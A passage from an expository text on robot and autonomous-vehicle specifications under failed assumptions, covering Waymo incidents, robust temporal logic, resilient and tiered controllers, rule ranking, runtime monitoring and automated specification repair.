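An incident can recur after a fix even if the fix worked. The bus update may have worked as intended, while wrong answers from remote agents caused some of the later violations. A count of incidents after the update can't separate failures of the update from agents' errors, which is why NHTSA's query also covers the causes. For the autumn closures, Waymo has so far cited only "unusual circumstances", so outsiders cannot tell whether the June update failed to fix the problem it was meant to fix or the cars encountered a new kind of closure.

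Fixes can also work against each other. After the power cut, Waymo reduced the number of questions its cars send to remote agents. After the construction-zone incidents, it gave those agents more ability to help a car that had entered a closed zone. Each change makes sense for the incident that prompted it, but Waymo still has to decide, for each kind of situation, whether the car or a person is more likely to be wrong and how long the car can safely wait.

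The most reliable remedy has been to keep the cars away from such conditions. Waymo's limits on flood-prone roads took effect on the day of the incident, and its withdrawal from freeways ended driverless trips through freeway construction zones. In specification terms, Waymo strengthened its environment assumption instead of improving its controller. Passengers lose some of the service, and the approach works only if the company can predict where the excluded conditions will occur, which is easy for a freeway and harder for a flash flood.

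The record consists mostly of failures, because nobody files a report when a car handles an odd junction well, so it does not show that patching can never succeed. One update to learned software may also improve behaviour in many situations that engineers never listed. But a company that expands to new cities and road types keeps adding situations while it repairs the old ones.

### One fault in a whole fleet

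Robotaxis that run the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas a human driver who misreads a line of cones is usually alone in it. Suppose that a car misreads one closure in a hundred, and that seven cars reach the same closure. If their errors were independent, the probability that all seven would enter would be 0.01⁷, or one in 100 trillion. If the software responds identically to the same cones in the same light, the probability is one in a hundred. Road workers would notice seven cars entering a closure, but an incident rate cannot distinguish the two cases, because the average is 0.07 cars per closure in both.

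A shared fault also affects many miles of driving before anyone removes it. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. The faulty bus software was in wide use for roughly eight weeks, which at that rate is about 16 million miles. The fleet has since grown. Waymo's recall of May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and its recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488.

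Cars can fail together even when each one behaves as designed, if they depend on the same limited resource. Suppose that each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of requesting help in any minute, and that remote agents can answer 20 requests a minute. On average 8 requests arrive each minute, and if the cars act independently, there are more than 20 in fewer than one minute out of 10,000. If a power cut raises the chance to 5% for every car, 40 requests arrive each minute at first, and a queue forms. The queue grows until about 400 cars are stopped, when the 400 still driving send about 20 requests a minute, which the agents can handle. Each car that requests help then waits about 20 minutes.

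These numbers are invented, but the San Francisco backlog also happened because the assumption that requests arrive independently failed for the whole fleet in one afternoon. On KQED radio, presenter Alexis Madrigal said the blackout had raised questions about the city's readiness for a serious emergency. An earthquake could put out the lights, block roads and overload the phone network at the same time, so cars would need more help while fewer requests got through.

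Sharing software has a large benefit too, since Waymo can correct thousands of cars in days, which nobody can do with human drivers. It can also release an update to part of the fleet first and watch for problems, but this catches only the problems that appear before the wider release. The August software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known school-bus violation came on 22 September.

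## Specifications that weaken gradually instead of failing outright

Waymo restricted its cars' behavior only after assumptions had failed on the road. A designer can also decide in advance what a robot must still guarantee when an assumption fails. If the specification says only that the assumptions imply the guarantees, one broken assumption releases the robot from every guarantee. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, gave formulas five truth values instead of two, so that a small violation by the environment permits only a small violation by the robot.

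### Five truth values for "always"

The statement □p is true only if p holds at every step of an infinite run. Robust LTL distinguishes four ways it can be false and ranks them from mildest to worst.

| Value | How p behaves over the run |
|---|---|
| 1111 | It holds at every step. |
| 0111 | It fails at some steps, but from some point on it always holds. |
| 0011 | It holds infinitely often and also fails infinitely often. |
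| 0001 | It holds at least once, but from some point on it never holds. |
| 0000 | It never holds. |

The four digits indicate, in order, whether p always holds, always holds from some point on, holds infinitely often, and holds at least once, with 1 for yes. Each condition implies all the later ones, so only five of the sixteen possible strings can occur.

The implication "assumption → guarantee" has the value 1111 if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's. Otherwise it has the value of the guarantee.

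Suppose a delivery robot must always be on schedule if the aisle is always clear. In one run, the aisle is blocked once and then stays clear forever, but the robot keeps falling behind schedule at every second step.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle clear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | always yes |
| On schedule | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | alternating |

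The Aisle is not always clear, but it is clear at every step from step 2 on, so the assumption "always clear" has the value 0111. The robot returns to schedule infinitely often but never stays on it, so the guarantee has the value 0011. Because this is lower than 0111, the implication also has the value 0011. In ordinary LTL the implication is true, because the Aisle was blocked once. If the robot had stayed on schedule from step 3 on, the guarantee would have the value 0111 and the implication 1111.

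In ordinary logic, "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". This equivalence doesn't work in robust LTL, because negation there turns every value below 1111 into 1111. In the example, "not always clear" would have the value 1111, so the single blockage would again make the whole implication true regardless of B. Tabuada and Neider therefore defined implication separately.

Other researchers have extended the five values to settings with chance and with several agents. In one formula from *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023), if a always holds with probability at least 0.9, then g must always hold with probability at least 0.95. If a holds only from some point on, then g must also hold from some point on, with the same probability thresholds. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) uses the five values for statements about what a group of agents can bring about.

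### What counts as a small violation

The designer only has to write an ordinary LTL formula, with no penalties or weights. But the grading is coarse. A robot that falls behind for one step and one that falls behind for a million steps both get 0111 if they eventually catch up for good. The value is also the same whether one assumption fails for a while or five do, because "and" takes the lowest value among its parts.

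The grading is dangerous for collisions. Suppose the guarantee is that the robot never shares a region with the obstacle. If somebody pushes the obstacle once, the robot can collide with it any finite number of times and the implication still has the value 1111. A designer should keep such a rule outside the implication wherever the robot can enforce it without the assumption.

An alternative is to count violations. *Being correct is not enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work that limits the ratio of the robot's violations to the environment's, for example to two late steps for every blocked one. This gives a bound, but the designer has to define what counts as one error on each side. Signal temporal logic measures distance instead. According to Tumova and colleagues, the degree to which a robot satisfies "always stay within wifi range" is its margin at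 the farthest point of the run. If the range is 20 metres and the robot strays to 23, the degree is −3, whether it stays there for a second or an hour.

Nobody can tell which of the five values applies while the robot is still operating. After the Aisle has been clear, blocked and clear again, an observer can rule out 1111 and 0000, but the other three remain possible. The controller also cannot know which blockage will be the last, so it has to keep trying to recover. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, built this requirement into a program that generates controllers from GR(1) specifications. These controllers break their safety guarantees only finitely often if the environment breaks its safety assumptions only finitely often.

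The finer grading also takes more computation. To verify a system, a program first translates the formula into an automaton. For ordinary LTL, the automaton's size can grow as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of distinct subformulas. Tabuada and Neider's translation raised the base to 5, and Anevlavis and colleagues reduced it to 3 for a large class of formulas. For n = 10, the three bounds are proportional to 1,024, about 9.8 million and 59,049, respectively. These are worst-case bounds, and the extra computation was fairly low in Anevlavis and colleagues' experiments. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time, as it does for ordinary LTL.

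### Doing better when the environment is not hostile

Synthesis from robust LTL finds a controller that guarantees a certain value against the worst environment, but the controller need not do better if the environment turns out to be harmless. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, illustrate this with a game of six positions in which the system tries to keep p true. If the environment plays well, the system can secure at most 0011. If the environment makes a mistake, the game reaches a position with two exits, one leading back to the start and the other to a position where p can stay true forever. An ordinary strategy may take either exit, because the worst-case calculation assumes the game never gets there.

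An adaptive strategy monitors the environment's moves and always aims for the best value it can still enforce. In the example, it takes the second exit and achieves 0111. It does no worse against an environment that makes no mistakes, where it still secures 0011. Nayak and colleagues also define strongly adaptive strategies, which steer the game towards positions where the environment has more chances to make mistakes. Such strategies do not always exist, but an algorithm can decide whether one does. Computing either kind takes doubly exponential time.

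The gain depends on moves that the environment cannot undo. Someone who leaves a door open today may shut it tomorrow, and a strategy based only on what the robot can enforce must allow for that. A robot in an ordinary building may therefore gain less than the system in the game.

### Tolerating a limited number of violations

Unlike robust LTL, which lets the guarantee weaken, a resilient controller keeps the full guarantee, but only while violations are few and far enough apart. *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (Huang, Schewe and colleagues, 2012) defines a system as k-resilient if it can survive up to k faults, recover, survive up to k more, and continue in this way forever.

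Suppose a robot drives along a ledge with three lanes, where lane 1 is farthest from the edge and lane 3 is next to it. Each slip moves the robot one lane towards the edge, and at each clean step, meaning one without a slip, it can steer one lane back. From lane 1 it survives two slips in a row but falls at the third, so it is 2-resilient there. After two slips, it needs two clean steps to return to lane 1 and reset the slip count to zero. If it gets only one, it reaches lane 2, and two more slips take it over the edge.

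The algorithm starts with every state that is not already a failure. It keeps the states from which the robot can stay in the set until a fault occurs, and can then return to the set despite up to k faults in total. It repeats this with the smaller set until the set stops changing. On the ledge with k = 2, the first round removes lane 3, the second removes lane 2, and lane 1 remains. With k = 3, no lane remains.

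Resetting the fault count after each repair makes a large difference when faults are rare. Huang and colleagues consider an aircraft on a 20-hour flight, where a fault occurs every ten hours on average and takes 36 seconds to repair. A design that survives only one fault per flight is overwhelmed on 59.4% of flights, while one that survives one fault at a time is overwhelmed on about 0.2%, because a second fault has to arrive during a repair. The second figure assumes that faults arrive independently, which would not hold against an opponent who knew the repair time and caused a second fault within the 36 seconds.

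Ehlers and Topcu adapted the idea to GR(1) in 2014. As Bloem and colleagues describe it, the robot must satisfy its guarantees if the environment breaks the safety assumptions no more than k times between violation-free periods that are long enough for the robot to recover. The adaptation excludes liveness assumptions because their violations don't happen at any particular step.

Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel (2017), in *DCSYNTH*, make the counting explicit. A step counts as one violation if at least one assumption is false, so two assumptions that fail together count once. The count resets after b steps in a row with no violation. Take k = 2 and b = 3, and write 0 for a step with a violation and 1 for a step without:

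0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1

The single clean step after the first violation does not reset the count, but the three clean steps after the second violation do. The two later violations are within the limit, so the guarantee holds throughout. If the limit of two applied to the whole run, the guarantee would lapse at the seventh step.

The largest number of assumption violations that a controller can tolerate is also a useful check on the specification. In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, Ehlers and Raman (2014) describe a robot on a grid that must visit a goal region whenever it receives a request, without hitting an obstacle. Requests may arrive only after the robot has signalled that it is ready. The specification assumes that the robot moves as commanded. Since the goal is one cell from the obstacle, Ehlers and Raman expected a controller to tolerate one wrong movement, but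 their program calculated that it could tolerate five. The specification did not require the robot ever to signal that it was ready, so the robot could prevent all requests and stay away from the obstacle. When they added this requirement, the number fell to one.

A controller may be able to tolerate violations of one assumption or of another but not of both, in which case Ehlers and Topcu's method lists the best available combinations for the designer to choose from. The computation works for one value of k at a time, so finding the highest k means repeating it, as *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) points out. That paper also describes a trade-off between resilience and how well the controller does its task. Once the environment exceeds k, a resilient controller is not required to do any more than an ordinary one.

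### Several models, each with its own guarantee

A designer can prepare for larger failures by writing several models of the environment, from optimistic to pessimistic, and attaching a separate guarantee to each. D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues did this for a robot that surveys five regions of a city and collects rewards (*Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments*).

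| Tier | Assumption about the environment | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each region always gives its expected reward. | The robot keeps collecting reward 1 together with another reward. |
| 3 | Region 1 gives reward 1 within five attempts. | The robot gets reward 1 within seven of its own actions. |
| 2 | The robot arrives where it is going, and region 1 keeps giving reward 1 eventually. | The robot keeps collecting reward 1 and returning to base. |
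| 1 | The robot may end up in a neighbouring region. | The robot avoids the more serious kind of damage. |

Each model permits everything that the models above it permit, and more. The program computes a controller for tier 1 first and then works upwards. It adds a special transition to each controller for every event that the tier's model rules out. For example, if the robot receives reward 2 in region 1, it takes such a transition and tier 4 switches off, while the three lower guarantees remain in force. A run of failed attempts to get reward 1 switches off tier 3, and arriving in the wrong region switches off tier 2. An event that even the tier 1 model rules out switches off all four tiers at once.

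The robot must be able to drop a tier at any moment without having already done something that the lower controller would have avoided. Each controller may therefore take only actions that the controllers below it would also allow. In tier 1, the robot never heads for region 3, because it might end up in region 4 and be damaged. The higher controllers must follow the same rule, so the pessimistic model keeps the robot out of region 3 even if its movements are perfectly reliable.

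A program can restore a lost tier by computing a new controller from the robot's current situation. Recovery matters because optimistic assumptions will fail sooner or later. If region 1 gives reward 1 on half of all attempts, five failures in a row, which break the assumption, happen in about 3% of rounds, so the assumption is more likely than not to fail within 22 rounds. However, someone or something has to decide when the disturbance is over, and D'Ippolito and colleagues leave this to machine learning or a human observer. An opponent who can cause one unexpected event can also push the robot back down each time it recovers.

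The combined controller had 2,427 states, and a laptop computed it in just under three seconds. D'Ippolito and colleagues also ran a similar mission on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in an office with landmarks at known positions. The rewards were coloured balls that people held up to its camera. When the experimenters broke an assumption of the top tier, the robot continued with the guarantee of a lower one. The trial shows that the switching works on a physical robot, but they chose which assumption to break and had already written a tier for it. Methods such as the one in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* instead change the specification while the robot is operating.

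### Choosing how far to weaken a requirement

Designing such tiers requires knowing which guarantee is achievable under which conditions. Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*, calculated this for a home robot that assists a person with memory loss. The robot should move slowly for safety but also help quickly. Six speed limits and ten time limits give 60 specifications, ranging from the strictest, with a maximum speed of 1 and one time step, to the loosest, with a maximum speed of 6 and ten time steps.

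These specifications form a lattice, an ordering in which some pairs can't be compared. Raising the speed limit or the time limit weakens a specification. But a specification with a speed limit of 2 and a time limit of 8 is neither weaker nor stronger than one with a speed limit of 5 and a time limit of 4.

For each specification, a program can calculate the probability that the robot helps the person in time, starting from the worst starting position. Each calculation took between ten seconds and a minute for a floor of 49 cells, so the whole lattice would take between ten minutes and an hour. A designer who wants, say, a 90% chance of success can skip most of these calculations, because weakening a specification never lowers the probability. The designer starts with the lowest speed limit and the longest time limit, then shortens the time limit whenever the robot reaches 90% and raises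 the speed limit whenever it does not. Each step eliminates a whole row or column of the lattice, so the designer can find the strictest specifications that meet the target with at most 15 of the 60 calculations.

The designer can see from the result what each relaxation gains. But the program assumes that the robot always takes the best possible action, so a real controller may do worse. It also models the person as moving at random, and someone who walks towards the robot or away from it would change the probabilities.

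### When no strategy is certain to succeed

If the obstacle may stay in the Aisle forever, no strategy guarantees that the factory robot will reach Loading. Ordinary synthesis then returns no strategy, but best-effort synthesis still returns one. In *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021), Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin define a best-effort strategy as one that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every environment where the other does and in at least one more.

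Waiting in Assembly until the Aisle clears, then crossing, dominates staying there forever, because it also succeeds when somebody removes the obstacle. Aminof and colleagues prove that a best-effort strategy always exists and that finding one for an LTL task is no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis. If some strategy is certain to succeed, every best-effort strategy is too.

The definition of a best-effort strategy does not use probabilities, so it often allows more than one strategy. Suppose the robot has enough battery to wait for the Aisle to clear or to take a long detour that may be locked, but not both. Each option succeeds in some environments where the other fails, so both are best-effort strategies, even if the detour is locked 99 days out of 100. A manager who knows how often the detour is locked should use a method with probabilities instead.

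The program of Wakankar and colleagues handles impossible tasks by having the designer separate hard requirements, which must always hold, from soft ones, which the controller satisfies where it can, in order of priority. In one test, six components shared a line that only one could use at a time, much as six robots might share a charger. No controller can guarantee all six a turn within two steps, so they made this a soft requirement and ranked the components. The program found a controller in about a second. The first component never waited more than two steps and the second never more than three, but the other four had no limit on their wait, which shows that a soft requirement can fail completely for low-ranked components.

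The controller also chooses the best option at each step without looking ahead, so it may miss a plan that would satisfy more requirements overall. In a related test with hard deadlines and ranked preferences, computing time rose from 0.014 seconds for four components to 14.8 seconds for six.

### Choosing which rule to break

When every available plan breaks a rule, minimum-violation planning ranks the rules by importance and chooses the plan that violates the most important ones least. Tumova, Hall and colleagues developed a version for safety rules in *Least-violating Control Strategy Synthesis with Safety Rules* (2013). They measure a violation by how much of the robot's run one would have to delete for the rest to obey the rule.

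Suppose a fallen pallet narrows an aisle in a warehouse. The robot has three rules, in order of importance:

1. Stay at least one metre from people.
2. Stay out of the forklift lane.
3. Deliver within five minutes.

Plan A delivers on time but squeezes past a worker, which breaks the first rule for 2 seconds. Plan B uses the forklift lane for 10 seconds and delivers 60 seconds late.

| | Too close to a person | In the forklift lane | Late |
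|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Plan B | 0 s | 10 s | 60 s |

The planner compares the plans on the first rule and considers the next rule only if they tie. Plan B wins because it has 0 seconds on the first rule and Plan A has 2. If the planner added up all the seconds instead, Plan A would win because its total is 2 and Plan B's is 70. The designer could make Plan B win here by giving each second near a person a weight of more than 35, but a long enough delay would outweigh that too.

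A strict ranking has the opposite fault. A tenth of a second too close to a worker counts for more than an hour in the forklift lane, so an error in the distance sensor could decide the plan. The ranking also favours doing nothing, because waiting ten minutes for somebody to move the pallet, if the robot can, breaks only the delivery rule and so beats both of the other plans. The designer may want that in a warehouse, but a robot whose task ranks last will abandon it whenever continuing would break any other rule. A designer can reduce both problems by ignoring violations below a small threshold, or by ranking a very long delay above a brief use of the forklift lane, but each remedy adds numbers that someone has to choose. RoboGuard, a safety system for robots directed by language models, also gives safety rules priority when they conflict with an instruction.

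### Ranked rules for automated driving

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a more flexible ranking for automated cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives the car's whole trajectory a score, which is zero if the car obeys the rule and increases with the severity of the violation. Two rules may have the same priority, or the designer may leave their order undecided. An authority could fix the main priorities, and a manufacturer could then settle the rest without reversing the authority's choices.

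An extra rule can help the car decide whether to enter a closed lane to escape a swerving lorry. The designer ranks avoiding the lorry above staying out of closed lanes, and ranks a new rule against endangering road workers above both. The car then enters the closed lane to escape only if no workers are in it. To apply the new rule, however, the car must detect the workers.

If a rulebook leaves two rules unranked, and one plan is better on the first rule while another is better on the second, the planner needs some other way to choose between the plans. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and people may disagree about how to rank many of them. A fixed priority may also be right in one situation and wrong in another, as with the care robot and the curtains.

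### Ranked rules under attack

An attacker can make a plan that normally breaks no rules break the most important one. Suppose the warehouse robot has another route that delivers on time, passes 1.2 metres from the worker and obeys all three rules when there is no attack. If an attacker can push the robot 0.3 metres towards the worker, the distance falls to 0.9 metres and the robot breaks the first rule. If a push cannot bring the robot within a metre of anyone under Plan B, then Plan B is the better choice under attack, even though it always breaks two rules.

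Niu, Fu and Clark compute such choices in *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* (2018), using the same kind of game between controller and attacker as the delivery drone study. When the attacker makes it impossible to complete every task, the controller gives up less important tasks to try to satisfy the most important ones. The exact calculation is a nonlinear optimisation problem that is slow to solve, so they also developed a faster heuristic.

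If nobody attacks, a robot with this protection uses the forklift lane and arrives late when it could have kept every rule. As with the two doors, whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. It also depends on how bad each violation would be, and a ranking gives only their order. To weigh a small chance of an attack near a worker against certain use of the forklift lane, the designer needs an estimate of how much worse the attack would be.

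## Detecting failed assumptions and repairing the specification during operation

Tiers and ranked rules determine, before a robot starts work, what it must still do if an assumption fails. The robot's software can instead detect the failure during operation and change the specification to fit. *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, by De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, defines execution monitoring as the robot's process of observing the world for discrepancies with its internal representation and recovering from them.

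Detecting a failed assumption is useful even when nothing can be repaired. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues warn of "silent mission failure", in which a user believes that the robot achieved its goals although an assumption failed during the mission. For example, a drone may complete its survey route even though its lens fogged up halfway.

### What a monitor can detect

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but a monitor has only the record of the run so far. It therefore returns one of three verdicts on an assumption: "true" if the assumption holds in every possible continuation of the run, "false" if it holds in none, and "not yet known" if it holds in some but not others.

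| Assumption | Can the verdict become "true"? | Can it become "false"? |
|---|---|---|
| □(obstacle(Walkway) → ○ obstacle(Walkway)) | no | yes, as soon as the obstacle leaves the Walkway |
| ◇ open(door) | yes, as soon as the door opens | no |
| □◇ open(door) | no | no |

A single step can refute a safety assumption, but no record can confirm one that constrains every future step. For a liveness assumption such as "the door is always eventually open", an example from Ehlers, Koenighofer and Bloem, the verdict stays at "not yet known" forever. No record can refute or confirm it, because a closed door may still open later and a door that has opened every day may now shut for good. A formula is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some further finite sequence of events would settle the verdict, so □◇ open(door) is not monitorable.

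Repair programs work from finite records, which can't show that an event assumed to happen eventually never will. Meng and Kress-Gazit's monitor therefore checks only safety assumptions. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* uses a weak form of "eventually" that allows the event to happen after the record ends, so no finite record can contradict an assumption that uses it.

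A designer can make a liveness assumption refutable by adding a deadline, such as "an obstacle in the Aisle leaves within ten minutes". However, this causes a false alarm whenever an obstacle would have left after the deadline. Suppose obstacles stay for five minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that one stays longer than t minutes is then e^(−t/5), so a ten-minute deadline gives a false alarm for 13.5% of obstacles. A thirty-minute deadline reduces this to 0.25%, but the robot then waits half an hour for an abandoned obstacle.

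The monitor must also check the assumptions the proof relies on. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, ensure this by using one model of the environment for both the proof and the monitor.

### Warning time and the switch to a simpler controller

An alarm prevents harm only if it leaves time to act. A robot needs more room than its braking distance, because it keeps moving at full speed until it starts to brake. A robot that can brake from 1 metre per second within 25 centimetres needs 75 centimetres if it starts to brake half a second after an obstacle appears.

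Reducing false alarms uses up some of that time. Suppose a sensor gives ten readings a second and one in 10,000 puts the obstacle in the wrong region. A monitor that reacts to every reading raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If it waits for three readings in a row that indicate a failed assumption, and errors are independent, false alarms practically disappear. The wait adds 0.2 seconds, or 20 centimetres of travel. But glare can spoil many readings in a row, and then the extra readings help much less.

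After an alarm, many designs switch to a simpler, trusted controller, an arrangement called the simplex architecture. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a similar scheme in which a monitor compares observations with the assumptions made at design time, and a mismatch puts the system into a "passive safe state".

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. A controller that only brakes has to take over at no less than the distance calculated above. The simple controller also depends on assumptions, such as that the floor is dry enough for the brakes to work. Rizwan notes in *Enhancing robot autonomy* that stopping generally prevents immediate harm but disrupts operations, and proposes a monitor that also guides the robot's planner towards recovery.

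### Repairing the factory robot's specification

Meng and Kress-Gazit automated every step from detecting a failed assumption to producing a new plan. In their factory example, the robot is in Assembly and has started move_1 when someone pushes an obstacle from the Walkway into the Aisle.

The monitor checks each transition, which consists of the sensor values before a step, the skill that was running, and the sensor values afterwards. Here the obstacle is no longer in the Walkway, so obstacle(Walkway) → ○ obstacle(Walkway) is false. The program stops move_1 while the robot is still in Assembly.

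It then relaxes the broken assumption by adding the observed transition with "or" (∨):

□((obstacle(Walkway) → ○ obstacle(Walkway)) ∨ seen)

Here "seen" stands for

robot(Assembly) ∧ obstacle(Walkway) ∧ move_1 ∧ ○ robot(Assembly) ∧ ○ obstacle(Aisle)

The full version also lists every proposition that was false. If a skill has an unexpected result, such as a slip into the Walkway, the program adds only the part of the transition that the robot controls. From then on, it treats the slip as a possible outcome of the skill.

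Next, the program sets the initial conditions to the current positions and puts the interrupted goal first, so that the robot resumes its task instead of starting again. It then runs the synthesis algorithm. The user assumed that the obstacle stays wherever it is, so the specification now implies that the obstacle will stay in the Aisle, which makes the task unrealizable with move_1 alone.

The program therefore searches for a new skill by altering the ones the robot has. It treats move_1 as two moves, one from Assembly to the Aisle and one from the Aisle to Loading. The second move ends in Loading, where the robot achieves its goal, so the search keeps that end and tries a different starting region. If it picks the Walkway, the second move now goes from the Walkway to Loading, and the search changes the first move to end in the Walkway. The new skill, move_2, goes from Assembly through the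 Walkway to Loading. The search can also keep a move's start and change its end. It makes these choices at random, so its running time varies.

Finally, the program discards any new skill the task does not need, and a motion planner looks for a path the real robot can follow. If the planner finds none, the program rules out that skill and continues the search. If the search fails altogether, the program stops the robot and tells the user.

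The robot can now reach Loading without waiting for anyone to clear the Aisle. But the new proof assumes that the obstacle will stay in the Aisle, and an assumption of the same kind has just failed.

### Three violations in one run

Meng and Kress-Gazit tested the method on Hello Robot's Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot had to take a cup to a loading table when the cup was empty and to an assembly table when it was full. A tall block stood in the way of the full cup, so the robot first had to move the block to another table. The experimenters broke three assumptions during a single run.

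| What changed | Relaxation | Search for skills | New synthesis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stone moved to the spot where the robot was going to put the block. | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s | The robot put the block where the stone had been. |
| The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it to the assembly table. | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s | The robot took the cup back to the loading table. |
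| A cone moved onto the robot's route. | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s | The robot used new routes around the cone. |

For the cup, the search produced two skills when one would have been enough. In another run, it found the single skill but took 38 seconds.

The robot completed its task after each violation, which is good evidence that the steps work together on a real machine. But it had nearly perfect information, because a motion-capture system tracked every object and a person entered the state of the cup on a keyboard. The experimenters also chose changes that the existing propositions could describe.

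The search is also slow on larger problems. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *INPROVF*, repeated the three factory violations five times each. Repair took 144 seconds on average, more than three times as long as the average search in the demonstration. On larger tasks, with 64 to 79 variables instead of 37, repair did not finish within 50 minutes. They let one of these searches continue without a time limit, and it ran out of memory after more than five hours.

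Their faster method asks a language model to propose new skills, which the synthesis program then checks. If the skills do not make the task realizable, the language model receives an explanation in plain English and tries again, up to five times. This repaired 35 of 36 runs across 12 violations. Without the explanations, the success rate fell from 97% to 72%. Meng and colleagues caution that the time comparison may be unfair, because the language model ran on faster, heavily optimised hardware. They used a model from September 2024, and current models are much stronger. A wrong proposal wastes time but does not pass the check, so this is safer than letting a language model write the rules.

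### Asking the user and patching the plan

The factory repair worked because there was a second route to Loading. Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, build recovery moves into the controller beforehand so that, where possible, the robot can still make progress while an assumption is violated. Their method also relaxes assumptions during operation, but when this makes the task unrealizable, the user has to supply a new assumption. In the factory, the new assumption is that the obstacle keeps leaving the Aisle, which makes the robot wait, the better response when there is no other route.

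Few users could write such an assumption in LTL. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017), the robot asks the user about it in plain language. The user gives an instruction, such as to sort coloured cubes into bins, and the software translates it into a specification. If the specification is unrealizable, the software computes a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to make the robot fail. From the counterstrategy it derives an assumption that would prevent the failure, such as that a cube will eventually appear, and asks the user to confirm it. It repeats this until the task is realizable or the user has rejected every suggestion.

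This all happens before the robot moves. Boteanu and colleagues demonstrated it on two tabletop tasks, sorting and stacking, where the user could see everything the questions referred to. In a large building, a user may not know whether the assumption is true but has a reason to say yes anyway, because the robot will not start otherwise.

In *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) also propose changes at design time, but theirs account for how the robot moves. In their example, a robot has to keep visiting a stockroom and two workstations and must not enter an occupied workstation. The task is realizable on a simple map, but it becomes unrealizable when the robot is modeled as unable to stop, because somebody might occupy a workstation just as the robot arrives.

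Their program found revisions covering 2,040 states in 17 minutes and summarised them for the user in two questions. In the first, the user had to decide whether to accept that workstation 1 never becomes occupied while the robot is within 1.32 metres of it. The second was the same for workstation 2, with a distance of 1.44 metres. These distances are useful because a manager could mark them with lines on the floor. But a third prompt read only "Livelock revisions found. Accept?", so the user had to approve a liveness assumption without seeing it.

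These revisions strengthen the assumptions, whereas Meng and Kress-Gazit's relaxation weakens them. If a user accepts a stronger assumption, the proof succeeds, but people may still come near the workstation.

If only the map has changed, the robot may not need a new specification. Meng and Kress-Gazit cite earlier methods that recompute only part of a plan. Suppose a mail robot has a plan for 200 regions and finds a corridor blocked. A program can keep the plan for the rest of the building and look for a route from the regions just before the blockage to any region where the old plan still works. This can be much faster than recomputing the whole plan, but it fails if the corridor was the only way through.

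### Repairing rules and safety shields

Sometimes neither a new skill nor a detour helps, because the guarantees contradict each other in the new situation. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using shields in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. A shield is a program, computed from a specification, that overrides any action by an agent that could break a rule. The agents in the study used reinforcement learning, meaning they learned by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

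One test simulated a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water and must be off after methane, because it could ignite the gas:

□(highwater → ○ pump)

□(methane → ○ ¬pump)

The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, no action satisfied both rules. The repair program first weakened the assumption to admit what had happened. The synthesis program then reported that the task was unrealizable, so a learning program looked for a weaker guarantee, and changed the first rule to

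□((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → ○ pump)

The new rule gives methane priority, and a person can read and check it. But the mine could now flood if the methane never cleared. Georgescu and colleagues therefore added the goal of repeatedly clearing high water, and had to assume that two consecutive steps without methane would keep occurring. No monitor can show that this assumption has failed.

After the violation, agents with the repaired shield satisfied the repaired rules in every test, while agents with the original shield never did. A fixed controller computed from the repaired rules also always succeeded, but its average reward was lower, at −1,018 compared with −765 for the agents with the repaired shield. The study measures success against the repaired rules, so a perfect score means that the agents obeyed the weaker rule, not the original one.

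The other test used Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine picks up divers before its oxygen runs out. When oxygen began to run out twice as fast below a certain level, the repair kept the rule that oxygen must never reach zero and dropped an obligation to reach a diver only when it had become impossible to meet. Shields based on the old oxygen model failed. Like the repair, two learning methods without a shield kept oxygen from running out, but they earned far less reward because they had learned to be very cautious. In the mine, the same two methods almost always failed after the change.

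A repair program can easily remove more of a specification than necessary. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* illustrates this with an arbiter that grants two devices access to a shared data line. The arbiter must eventually answer each request, never serve both devices at once, and grant nothing while the line is locked. The specification assumes that the line is never locked (written □ active). When somebody locks it, an earlier repair method drops both this assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked line.

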